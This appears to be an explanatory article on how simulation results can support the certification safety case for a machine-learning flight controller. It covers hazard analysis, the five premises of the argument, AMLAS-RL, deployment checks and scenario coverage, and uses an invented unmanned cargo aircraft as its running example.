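# Simulation as Evidence in the Safety Case for a Machine-Learning Flight Controller

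## Learned flight controllers and what certification requires of them

A flight controller turns measurements of an aircraft's motion into commands for its control surfaces and engines, many times a second. Engineers normally write its control laws by hand, as equations whose constants they tune and test. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training instead. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, which a training program changes until the network flies a simulated aircraft well.

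Civil aircraft need approval from a regulator before they enter service, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. To get flight software approved, developers have long had to show that each piece of code carries out a written requirement. Nobody knows how to do that for the numbers inside a trained network, so developers of learned controllers get much of their evidence from simulated flights. They use it to support a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

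### What the controller does

*Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) describes a simulation of a learned controller flying a Cessna Citation 500 business jet. A hundred times a second, the controller receives the aircraft's rotation rates about three axes, airspeed, angle of attack, sideslip angle, pitch, roll, heading and height. It then sets the deflections of the elevator, ailerons and rudder. Other controllers also command thrust. Each command changes the motion that the sensors measure a hundredth of a second later, so a small error can grow within seconds if the controller keeps responding badly.

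An autopilot that picks or follows a route works a layer above the flight controller. It chooses a heading or an altitude, and the flight controller moves the control surfaces to achieve it. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, similarly distinguish low-level control, such as holding an attitude, from high-level control, such as path planning. Much of the news about "AI pilots" concerns the upper layer. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes*, from May 2026, describes a system by the startup Merlin Labs that interprets radio instructions with a language model and turns the aeroplane once the test pilot says "Authorize". An advisory system is further still from the control surfaces, since it only shows a recommendation and a pilot decides whether to act on it.

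The distinction matters for safety because it determines how much time anyone has to catch a mistake. A crew can spend several minutes questioning a strange route but has only a second or two to correct a wrong elevator command close to the ground. EASA (2026) similarly grades AI systems by the human role. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system acts under human oversight, and a Level 3 system runs with little or no human intervention in real time. A learned controller on an aircraft with no pilot belongs at Level 3.

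Hand-written control laws generally work well. Neumark (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, describes the usual method, gain scheduling. Engineers tune a set of constants for each of many flight conditions, and the flight computer interpolates between the sets as speed and height change. Performance drops when something such as ice or a damaged surface makes the aircraft behave differently from the one they tuned for. Engineers can tune for particular faults in advance, but not for every possible fault. A network trained across many damaged and undamaged versions of an aircraft might cope with more of these faults.

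Flight tests of learned controllers have had mixed results so far. NASA and Boeing worked on neural flight control from 1999 to 2009 and flew it on a modified F-15B. According to Emami and colleagues, the networks improved pitch performance when the engineers mimicked structural damage. With control-surface faults, the results ranged from slightly better pitch response to occasional rolling oscillations that the pilot's inputs helped sustain.

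### Training by trial and error in a simulator

Suppose a company builds a twin-engine unmanned cargo aircraft and wants a learned controller to land it. The controller takes over at 500 feet above the runway. Fifty times a second, it reads airspeed, attitude, rotation rates, height and position relative to the runway, and it commands the elevator, ailerons, rudder and the thrust of each engine. During the approach, the wind may gust, an engine may lose power, and a sensor may freeze or drift, with no pilot aboard to take over.

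The company would probably train this controller by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score:

1. Engineers build a simulator, a program that computes how the aircraft moves in response to commands, wind and faults. Researchers at Delft University of Technology built the Citation model from data recorded on a real research aircraft.
2. They write a reward, a number that the simulator issues at every time step. Staying near the glide path earns a little, a gentle touchdown earns more, and a crash costs a great deal.
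3. The network starts with arbitrary numbers inside it, so its first commands are close to random and most of the early landings end in wreckage that costs nothing.
4. A training algorithm looks at which commands led to higher reward and changes the network so that it issues such commands more often.
5. The cycle repeats over a very large number of simulated landings, with different winds, loads and faults, until the score stops improving.
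6. Engineers freeze the network and install it on the aircraft.

The algorithm is designed to increase the expected total reward of a flight, J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive time steps and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes earlier rewards count more than later ones. Many algorithms train two networks together. The actor issues the commands, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current state. The algorithm uses that estimate to determine whether a command was better or worse than expected.

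During training, engineers often vary the simulated aircraft's mass, drag or motor strength from one flight to the next, so that the network cannot depend on one exact set of values. This is called domain randomisation. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) examined its effect on a small quadcopter to learn how far the simulator and the real machine differ.

Two features of this procedure cause trouble later for the safety case. First, training maximizes the average reward, which rare disasters barely change. Suppose that, in the invented example, a good landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 1,000. A controller that crashes once in 100,000 landings then scores only about 0.01 points per landing below a perfect one. That difference would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary noise of training, so the algorithm would get almost no signal to remove the last crash.

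Simulators are used both to train the controller and to test it. The Citation study assumed ideal sensors, with no noise or delay. A network trained under that assumption gets no experience of sensor noise, and a thousand more test flights in the same simulator would not include any. New test scenarios can help detect a controller that has overfitted to its training flights, but they are generated by the same equations. Only measurements from outside the simulator, above all from the real aircraft, can expose an error that training and testing share.

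### Learned controllers that have flown

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (October 2026) described a small fixed-wing drone whose simulation-trained controller intercepted virtual targets in real flight, after difficult early attempts. The Crazyflie work (March 2026) put a simulation-trained network on a palm-sized quadcopter with no further tuning on the hardware. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws…*, reported that a controller flown on a Cessna Citation II, the largest aircraft of the three, met its design criteria in 16 of 21 trials during 2022 and 2023.

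Unlike the others, the Citation controller had no training before take-off. It learned in flight how the aircraft responds, from 20 to 25 seconds of test inputs, and the team reset it after each trial. All five failures came in trials where it learned in separate stages; once the team let it learn continuously, the remaining eleven trials succeeded. That is a good flight-test result, but it is awkward for a safety case because the controller changes during flight. The invented cargo aircraft carries what *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) calls a static model. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so ground tests examine the same function that later flies.

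Simulation-trained agents have also flown full-size fighters. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (2026) reports flights on the Swedish Gripen E. DARPA (2026), the US defence research agency, is doing similar work on F-16s, with a pilot in the cockpit who can switch back to human control. That ability to switch back provides much of the safety, and the cargo aircraft has no equivalent.

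No learned flight-control function appears to hold civil certification today. The clearest recent source is a July 2026 trade press article, *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* in Military & Aerospace Electronics, which reports that the industry has not handed flight-critical decisions to machine learning. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) found no AI components on commercial aircraft, even in the entertainment systems. The Merlin aeroplane flies under an "experimental" label, and EASA's first rules for AI are still a proposal.

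Regulators already approve automated flight systems. AVweb's *Phenom 300EV Earns Triple Certification* describes a light jet, approved in August 2026 by the American, European and Brazilian regulators, that can choose an airport and land itself if the pilot collapses. AVweb's *Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification* reports the approval, a few months later, of a system that controls pitch and bank during the initial climb. Neither article mentions a learned component, but the FAA still proposed extra conditions for the take-off system because its existing standards were based on a pilot flying the manoeuvre by hand.

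### The safety target

To begin certification, engineers list the aircraft's functions, work out how each could fail, and rank the failure conditions by their consequences. They do this before considering how the software works. According to Luettig and colleagues, the safety engineer then assigns each condition a maximum probability per flight hour, which is lower for worse consequences. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) reproduce the conventional scale in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*.

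| Severity of the failure condition | Tolerated probability per flight hour | Term for that probability | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | May exceed 1 in 100,000 | Probable | D |
| Major | At most 1 in 100,000 | Remote | C |
| Hazardous | At most 1 in 10 million | Extremely remote | B |
| Catastrophic | At most 1 in a billion | Extremely improbable | A |

Durand and colleagues illustrate the ranking with a hypothetical aircraft. Feeding the aircraft a wrong pitch angle is catastrophic, a wrong latitude is hazardous, and failing to detect the runway is major, since other systems or a go-around can still save the flight.

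A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 330 years to accumulate that many. No flight-test programme comes close, which is the most obvious reason simulation is attractive.

In the invented example, the developer classifies loss of control during landing as catastrophic because the aircraft could come down on people near the airport. The learned controller works only during landings, so a limit per landing is more useful than one per flight hour. If flights average two hours and each ends in one landing, a limit of one in a billion per flight hour becomes two in a billion per landing, or one loss of control in 500 million landings.

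The numerical target applies to the failure condition, which can have several causes and several defences. Suppose a conventional system has two independent channels, each failing once in 100,000 hours. Both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, so the pair meets a target that neither channel could meet alone. Duplicating a learned controller does not give this benefit, because two identical networks given the same odd sensor reading will issue the same wrong command. Luettig and colleagues met this problem in their case study of a learned system that identifies cabin and emergency lights, and concluded that the emergency-lighting version needed dissimilar redundant parts.

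### Assurance levels and the traceability problem

The last column of the table gives the development assurance level, which governs how thoroughly a developer must specify, write, review and test an item. Level A is the most demanding. The detailed industry standards are ARP4754B for developing the whole system, ARP4761A for the safety assessment and DO-178C for software. Severity determines both the probability and the level, so the two are easy to confuse, but doing everything that Level A demands does not yield a failure rate for the software. Code does not wear out, and a mistake in it is either present or absent and takes effect whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. The standards therefore aim to prevent mistakes and to find those that get in.

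The core of that process is traceability. Under DO-178C, as Durand and colleagues explain, a developer must be able to trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of those lines and the test results. All code must also trace back to a requirement. For the invented aircraft, one requirement might forbid a bank of more than five degrees below 100 feet. In a hand-written controller, an engineer can point to the few lines that compare the height with 100 feet and limit the bank command. To verify the requirement, it is enough for a reviewer to read those lines and a tester to fly the simulator at 99 and 101 feet.

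A trained network has no lines of code that implement a specific flight requirement, such as one on bank angle. Its code is a short routine that multiplies and adds numbers, and the same routine could run a network that recognises handwriting. Everything specific to landing an aircraft is in the network's weights. A developer can therefore trace the routine to a requirement and still learn nothing about how the network controls bank angle. Tests that exercise every decision in the code, which Level A requires, also reveal little, because a handful of runs will cover nearly all of it.

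Durand and colleagues give several reasons why engineers cannot simply trace a model's parameters. One is size, because models often have millions of parameters and different subsets become active for different inputs. This is perhaps the weakest reason for flight controllers. The Crazyflie controller has four hidden layers of 32 neurons, linked by about 3,200 parameters, few enough to print on a dozen pages. Reading them would not help, because training found the values, and no single one implements a requirement or a physical law that an engineer started from. The quantities the network computes between input and output also need not match anything an engineer has a name for. EASA notes, more mildly, that learned behaviour may be hard to describe fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones.

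One answer is to trace the training data instead of the code. Durand and colleagues want developers to put data under the same version control as a design drawing, and to keep a certification set that the people who train the model never see. This suits a network that detects runways in photographs better than a controller trained by reinforcement learning, whose data do not exist until it starts flying and change as it improves. For such a controller, a developer could trace the simulator, the reward and the range of conditions used in training. Guidance on reinforcement learning has been slow to arrive. Agogino and colleagues, writing at NASA to inform the FAA, confined their recommendations to networks trained on labelled examples, and EASA added reinforcement learning to its draft guidance only in June 2026.

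Durand and colleagues go further and propose certifying the network without examining its internal workings. They treat a learned component like a piece of hardware. The developer follows the software process that the assurance level demands, then estimates the component's probability of failure by testing it across its operating conditions. Software certification has never had such an estimate, and simulation is the obvious way to get one. They acknowledge that EASA considers the estimate necessary but not sufficient. Their example is also a far easier case than a flight controller. It is a runway detector that never moves the controls. Conventional systems bound and check its output, and its notional target is one failure in 10,000 approaches. The hypothetical landing controller moves the control surfaces itself, and its target is 50,000 times stricter.

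### The operational design domain

Any such number needs a statement of the conditions under which it holds. The operational design domain is the declared set of conditions in which the learned controller is meant to work. Agogino and colleagues define it as the part of the intended operating environment, including all foreseeable conditions, for which engineers design the system. Durand and colleagues ask for an exhaustive list of conditions and the proportion in which the developer expects each to occur.

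For the invented cargo aircraft, the list might include paved runways longer than 1,500 metres, a steady crosswind of up to 20 knots, additional gusts of up to 15 knots, any legal landing weight, and no ice. The developer also declares that the controller must cope with the loss of one engine, one airspeed sensor or one height sensor. If the forecast is outside the list, the aircraft does not depart, or it diverts.

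Whether the aircraft meets its target can depend on how often it encounters each condition in its declared domain. Suppose the controller loses control once in 10 million landings in strong gusts and practically never otherwise. At an inland airport where 1% of landings are in strong gusts, it would lose control once in a billion landings, within the limit of two in a billion. On a windy coast where 10% of landings are in strong gusts, the same controller in the same declared domain would lose control ten times in a billion landings, five times the limit.

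## The safety case argument from simulation results, premise by premise

The simulation log records how many landings a particular version of the network flew and in how many it lost control. For the hypothetical cargo aircraft, the developer needs to support a much stronger claim, that the real aircraft will lose control no more than twice in a billion landings. The safety case has to set out in writing each step from the simulation results to that claim, so that someone who doesn't work for the developer can check it.

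### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a set of test results, and an argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms similarly. In the templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for the British defence laboratory Dstl, an unjustified claim becomes an assumption.

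Engineers often draw the structure as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how smaller goals add up to a larger one, a solution points to evidence, and context gives the conditions under which a goal holds. A small goal-structured case for the invented landing controller might run as follows:

- Goal 1: The learned controller is acceptably safe for landing the cargo aircraft.
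  - Context: the operational design domain declared for the aircraft.
  - Strategy: argue separately over each hazard to which the controller can contribute.
    - Goal 2: The list of hazards is complete.
      - Solution: the hazard analysis report.
    - Goal 3: The aircraft loses control in at most two of every billion landings.
      - Solution: results of the simulated landings.
      - Solution: flight-test measurements compared with the simulator.
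    - Goal 4: The aircraft touches down off the runway in at most two of every 10 million landings.
      - Solution: results of the simulated landings.

Bloomfield and colleagues ask reviewers to look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false. For example, a hundred losses of control in a billion simulated landings would rebut Goal 3. An undercutting defeater only removes the support for the claim. If an engineer discovers that the simulator leaves out the cushion of air under a wing near the ground, Goal 3 may still be true, but the simulated landings no longer support it.

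### Where regulators require a safety case

Safety cases are a long-standing practice in Britain, where operators of offshore oil platforms and nuclear sites have to produce them and the Ministry of Defence asks its contractors for them under Defence Standard 00-56. In *Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments*, Ryan, Badyal and colleagues set out to show that the risk from their mine-inspection drone was tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, in line with British workplace safety regulations. Some drone operators also write a safety case to get permission for a particular kind of flight. Ryan and colleagues cite one from NASA's Langley Research Center that supported a certificate for flying beyond the pilot's line of sight.

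In civil type certification, the approval of an aircraft design, the applicant and the regulator agree which rules apply and how the applicant will show compliance with each. For software, the usual means of compliance is the DO-178C standard. The applicant then shows compliance rule by rule, and no single document has to argue that the whole aircraft is safe.

Complying through accepted methods suits familiar technology, where long experience supports each method. Since nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements, the developer of a learned controller has to propose another means of compliance and persuade the regulator that it is good enough. That justification will look much like a safety case, even where no rule requires one. Bloomfield and colleagues see the same trend in other industries, where novel technology is moving assurance from detailed conformance towards arguments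 about outcomes.

### Five premises

Inferring the real aircraft's failure rate from simulated landings requires five premises. The findings in the right-hand column are invented.

| Premise | A finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|
| 1. The developer has identified the hazards. | The analysis stopped at touchdown, but the aircraft can veer off the runway while braking. |
| 2. The simulated scenarios cover those hazards. | No simulated landing combined a failed engine with a strong gust. |
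| 3. The number of runs supports the claimed failure rate. | The developer claims one loss of control in 500 million landings after simulating 1 million. |
| 4. The simulator predicts the real aircraft. | The real engines take twice as long to reach full thrust. |
| 5. The software and hardware tested are those that will fly. | The developer retrained the network after the test campaign. |

All five premises have to hold, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. Simulating ten times as many landings helps with premise 3 but does little for the rest. Developers can easily forget this because extra runs are usually the simplest thing to add. Premises 2, 3 and 4 raise technical questions about coverage, statistics and simulator validation. The case can also fail on premise 1 or 5, though these can look like paperwork beside the others.

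### Premise 1: identifying the hazards

Engineers normally begin with a functional hazard assessment, which ranks failure conditions to set the safety target. This works for a learned controller too, because the assessment concerns the controller's output, not its internal workings. Finding causes is harder, because a fault tree traces an accident back to the parts that failed, and a network can give a disastrous command even when none of its weights have changed since training.

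System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For every command in the diagram, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. For each unsafe case, they identify possible causes and then write a requirement.

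*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to a hypothetical flight test. A neural network would fly a jet into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. A separate run-time assurance function would alter the network's commands if they risked a collision or an exit from the test area, and a safety pilot could take over at any time. The paper lists five accidents and six hazards, including loss of separation, loss of control and an excessively aggressive manoeuvre, and 14 common-cause scenarios, such as GPS dropout, a distracted pilot and flight through another aircraft's jet wash.

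Many of the resulting requirements apply to the systems around the network. The lead aircraft's position report might be wrong or missing, so the wingman has to check the reported values for plausibility and tolerate small delays. The run-time assurance function must stay within the limits of the airframe and the pilot's body, because too violent a recovery is itself a hazard. The team also found that the crew could switch the network on when the aircraft was already too close to the boundary, or to the lead aircraft, for anything to prevent a violation. They therefore called for a check before activation.

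The hypothetical cargo aircraft has the same weak point at 500 feet, where the learned controller takes over from the previous autopilot. At that point the aircraft might be too fast, or too far to one side, to land safely. No number of simulated landings would reveal this problem if they all started near the glide path.

Hobbs and colleagues analysed a test in daylight and good weather with a pilot on board, which is much easier than routine service without a pilot. Analysts using STPA also cannot prove that the list is complete. Goal 2 in the example case therefore depends on the method, the people who applied it and the results of later testing.

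### Discovering hazards, setting requirements and verifying them

Simulation depends on premise 1 but can also help with it. STPA examines separate commands, and a single network that flies a whole mission has few obvious ones. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore divided a delivery drone's simulated mission into phases and disturbed the drone in each to see what went wrong. The drone got around an obstacle every time in calm air, 95% of the time in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 metres per second and 40% at 18. A cluster of three trees reduced the rate to 90% even without wind.

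These results are good for discovering hazards. A simulated failure is worth investigating even when the simulator is crude, because engineers can examine the scenario by other means and a false alarm only wastes their time. Using the results to set a requirement, such as a wind limit, is more demanding because the simulator must be roughly right about where performance starts to fall. Verification is the most demanding use because it relies on the absence of failures, which is weak evidence unless all five premises hold.

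Senczyszyn and colleagues moved quickly from the first use to the last, concluding that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, including winds up to 4.5 metres per second. The published success rates appear to come from 20 flights per condition, so a 95% success rate means one failure. A drone that failed one time in five would still have no more than one failure in about 7% of such tests. The drone had also broken its minimum separation of 0.25 metres in calm air, around a single tree. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee finding every loss scenario.

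Ryan and colleagues judged simulation useful for early feedback and for developing requirements, but limited as assurance for a mature design. They simulated a mine drone with no learned controller, which was meant to fly home by reversing its recorded commands if it lost contact with its pilot. In simulation it at first failed to reverse them, which exposed a logic error. It also drifted, which strengthened the case for requiring it to navigate by markers and other features in the tunnel. When the team tried to use the simulator for assurance, they found that identical runs gave different results, that collision detection was switched off for the tunnel walls, and that nobody had quality-assured the software tools.

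### AMLAS and AMLAS-RL

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), from the University of York, sets out a method for building the safety case of a machine-learning component while engineers develop it. Each of its six stages supplies an argument pattern that the team fills in with its own evidence. The method suits supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. Reinforcement learning is harder to fit into a safety case, as Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues also observe in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025). They tried their own framework on three small-drone applications.

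Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted the York method to create AMLAS-RL. Their case study uses a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or lingering in any of eight unsafe zones.

1. Safety scoping. The team describes the system and its environment and allocates safety requirements to the learned component. The vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions.
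2. Safety requirements. The team translates these into terms that engineers can train and test against. For an object detector, that might mean a limit on missed objects. The vehicle's network controls everything the vehicle does, so the requirements carried over unchanged.
3. Data management. AMLAS asks whether the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. AMLAS-RL asks the same of the simulator that generates them. The simulator must reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating environment and supply the inputs that the network will receive in service. The team also writes plans for training and internal testing, while an independent group writes a verification plan that the developers do not see.
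4. Model learning. The developers choose a reward, train the network and test it themselves.
5. Model verification. The independent group carries out its own plan. It ran 500 random missions, then 250 that started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also used 5,000 missions to build a simplified probability model for a model checker, a program that calculates how likely each outcome is.
6. Model deployment. Engineers integrate the network into the full system, test it in operational scenarios and log its errors.

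| Test | Missions | Reached the goal (at least 60%) | Average steps in unsafe zones (limit 20) | Hit the obstacle (at most 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Random verification | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 5,000 | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed every general test but missed two of its three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to stage 3, so the vehicle never reached stage 6. These failures are a good argument for an independent verification plan, because the developers had found nothing wrong in their own thousand missions.

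The drop from 60.8% to 57.6% is well within chance variation for samples of this size. The rise in time spent in unsafe zones is larger, but the requirement limits each mission to 20 steps in those zones, and the test results are averages. With an average of 15.9 steps, many missions could still be well over the limit, so even the passing results do not show that the vehicle met the requirement.

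The published formulas also contain errors. The model-checker formulas swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as written they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward the vehicle for collisions. The results only make sense if the team used the intended versions, but a similar error in working code would be a real defeater. Reviewers of a safety case need to check the formal version of each requirement against the sentence it came from.

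Two of the five premises get little scrutiny in this example. AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct and leaves their justification to the wider safety case, so most of premise 1 falls outside the method. Imrie and colleagues assume premise 4 by treating the simulator as a perfect copy of the vehicle's world. They plan to repeat the study with a physical robot.

### Overarching Properties

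The FAA has sponsored a different route, which could become an alternative means of compliance for software that does not fit existing standards. It replaces a long list of process objectives with three Overarching Properties, and the applicant argues that the product has all three. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) apply these properties to a neural network in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. Their report is research for the FAA and does not represent its policy.

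- Intent: what the developers have specified correctly and completely captures what the people who need the system want.
- Correctness: the finished product does what the specification describes, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the product that the specification did not call for does no unacceptable harm.

Innocuity is the difficult property to show for a network. In ordinary software, an engineer can find a function that no requirement calls for and remove it or show that it is harmless, but nobody can pick out the surplus parts of a network. Paul and colleagues therefore ask the developer to identify every way the network's behaviour could contribute to harm, including a wrong answer to a normal input, and to mitigate each one with a requirement on either the network component or the equipment that receives its output.

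The example is a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a network that estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its heading. A flight management system combines the three estimates and commands the autopilot. A failure could be catastrophic, so the system is assigned Level A. The network learned from about 179,000 images that other researchers had collected in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. Its average squared error on test images was about 3 to 4 by day and 15.7 at night.

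No requirement on the network can rule out a wrong estimate at night. Instead, the flight management system must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This helps only if the networks make different mistakes. Three networks trained on the same data might all make the same mistake, much as identical copies would, and the system would not announce a failure.

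The approach helps organise the argument and forces the developer to look for protection outside the network, but it does not supply a failure rate. Paul and colleagues list how to quantify a network's failure probability as an open question, so premise 3 is no better supported than before. Their arguments also cover only supervised learning and would need reworking for a landing controller trained by trial and error.

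### Premise 5: the network tested and the network that flies

Paul and colleagues check the network twice, once after training and again on the flight hardware or a suitable stand-in. The second check matters because developers usually train on powerful processors that store each number in 32 bits, while an aircraft's computer is often smaller and may use shorter numbers to save time and memory. To transfer the network, engineers export it to an exchange format, may round its numbers to fewer bits (quantisation), generate source code and compile that for the flight processor. Each step can slightly change the output, as can adding the same numbers in a different order.

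Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose a way to determine how much a deployed network may differ from the trained one. If the largest permitted error is 1.0 and the trained network's largest error on the test data is 0.55, the deployed version can differ from the trained one by up to 0.45 on those data and still meet the limit. To check the deployed version, engineers need only compare it with the trained one.

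The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French laboratory ONERA, tried this on two helicopter networks. One network estimates the aircraft's weight, and its strictest accuracy measure allowed a difference of 0.008. On an embedded processor, the 32-bit version differed from the original by less than a millionth across 4,288 samples. In tests on a server, versions using 16-bit and 14-bit integers stayed within the margin, while 12-bit and 10-bit versions exceeded it.

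A controller's error moves the aircraft and so changes the controller's next input, whereas an estimator's small error stays small because it does not affect the next measurement. Feedback will usually correct a tiny discrepancy, but perhaps not during a strong gust a few feet above the runway. Engineers therefore have to test the converted network in complete simulated landings as well as compare single outputs.

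*Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) describes checks of this kind on a 56-gram drone with an 8-bit network. The developers compared the success rates of the converted and original networks in two simulators and found no difference beyond the noise. They also replayed recorded flight data through the program installed on the drone, and its commands matched the reference commands with a correlation of 1.00. Commands that were always 10% too large would also give a correlation of 1.00, so a safety case should also report the largest difference between the two sets of commands.

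Other conversions have reduced performance. According to *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (2025), rounding a network after training often gives worse results than including the rounding in training. In *Quantized Deep Path-following Control on a Microcontroller* (2023), an 8-bit network steered a ground robot slightly less accurately than the method it replaced, even with a simple extra controller to compensate for the rounding.

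Premise 5 can fail because of timing even when every number is right. The invented landing controller issues a command every 20 milliseconds. If the flight computer needs 30 milliseconds to compute each one, the aircraft will fly on outdated commands, a delay that never occurred in the simulator. Small networks can be fast enough to avoid this. The network in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) takes about 0.09 milliseconds to run on a drone's flight controller. The drone's position and speed in flight largely matched the simulation, but its motor commands differed more. The paper attributes this to inaccurate estimates of how quickly the motors respond, which is a problem with premise 4.

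Hardware-in-the-loop simulation, which connects the real flight computer to a simulated aircraft, helps engineers tell such causes apart. Any change from the earlier software-only results must come from the computer, the converted network or the connections between them. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AI agents for the US Air Force's X-62A, a modified F-16, progressing from software simulation to hardware in the loop and then to flight.

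The simulator must also process sensor data the same way the aircraft does before passing it to the network. Paul and colleagues point out that if the aircraft processes its sensor data differently from the way the developers did in testing, the properties they verified may no longer hold. For the cargo aircraft, a smoothing filter on the height sensor that was absent from the simulator would be such a difference.

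Retraining is probably the most common threat to this premise. Suppose the network crashes in one of 100 million simulated landings after the height reading freezes, and the developer trains it further to fix the problem. This may change weights throughout the network, and the new version might fail where the old one did not. With hand-written code, an engineer can often show which functions a change affects and repeat only the relevant tests. A network isn't divided into functions in this way, so the developer needs to repeat all the simulated landings on the version that will fly.

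## Hazardous scenarios and what it means to cover them

A scenario is a specified course of events for all or part of a flight, including the starting state, the weather, and any faults or other traffic. It is hazardous if a wrong or late response by the controller can lead to an accident. Premise 2 is that the simulated scenarios cover the hazards. A reviewer needs to know how the scenarios were chosen to judge whether passing 10,000 of them supports this premise. For example, 10,000 landings in light winds provide almost no evidence about an engine failure in a gust.

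Coverage is the share of a defined set of scenarios that testing has exercised. Until the developer defines that set, nobody can tell whether a given number of simulated landings is enough.

### Four meanings of coverage

Engineers use "coverage" to mean coverage of at least four different sets: the hazards on a list, the parameters of the operational design domain, combinations of those parameters, and real operations in proportion to how often they occur.

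Suppose the developer of the invented cargo aircraft describes each landing by ten parameters: crosswind, headwind, gust strength, loss of engine power, airspeed at handover, sideways offset at handover, landing weight, load position, air temperature and runway wetness. Each has five levels. For crosswind, these might be 20 knots from the left, 10 from the left, none, 10 from the right and 20 from the right. The developer simulates 50 landings, chosen so that any two levels of different parameters occur together in at least one landing. The hazard count and the last row of the table are invented, and the other figures are calculated.

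| Set to cover | Size of the set | Covered by the 50 landings |
|---|---|---|
| Listed hazards | 8 | 8 (100%) |
| Levels of each parameter | 50 | 50 (100%) |
| Pairs of levels | 1,125 | 1,125 (100%) |
| Triples of levels | 15,000 | At most 6,000 (40%) |
| Combinations of all ten parameters | 9,765,625 | 50 (0.0005%) |
| Real operations | All landings the fleet will make | Perhaps 1% take place in conditions like those tested |

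All of these figures describe the same 50 landings, so a safety case that claims "100% coverage" has to state which set it means.

Coverage of listed hazards is the easiest to achieve, because one landing per hazard is enough. Loss of directional control near the ground might be a single line in the hazard analysis, yet dozens of scenarios could cause it. This coverage is mainly useful for finding hazards that nobody tested.

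Covering the parameters of the operational design domain works only if the developer has declared the ones that matter. Lukić, Sprockhoff and colleagues (2023), at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), simulated an airliner passing close to a small aircraft to test a program that detects other aircraft. Their simplified domain had two parameters, an altitude difference of up to 100 feet and a combined speed of up to 500 knots. In one encounter, both stayed nearly constant, at 100 feet and about 400 knots, but the program detected the airliner at only three of the eight logged points. Something outside the declared domain, probably distance, must have determined the outcome, although the team concluded that the domain held.

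Lukić and colleagues also note that one parameter's permitted range can depend on another's value. The cargo aircraft might accept a 20-knot crosswind on a dry runway but only 10 knots on a wet one. A plain grid would include landings the aircraft would never attempt, and a developer who counted them would get a misleading percentage.

Other DLR researchers are trying to make such definitions more systematic. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the domain as a table that includes parameter ranges and distributions, so a developer can check the data against it. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes a tool, still in development, that generates scenarios inside the domain and at its edges and evaluates their coverage.

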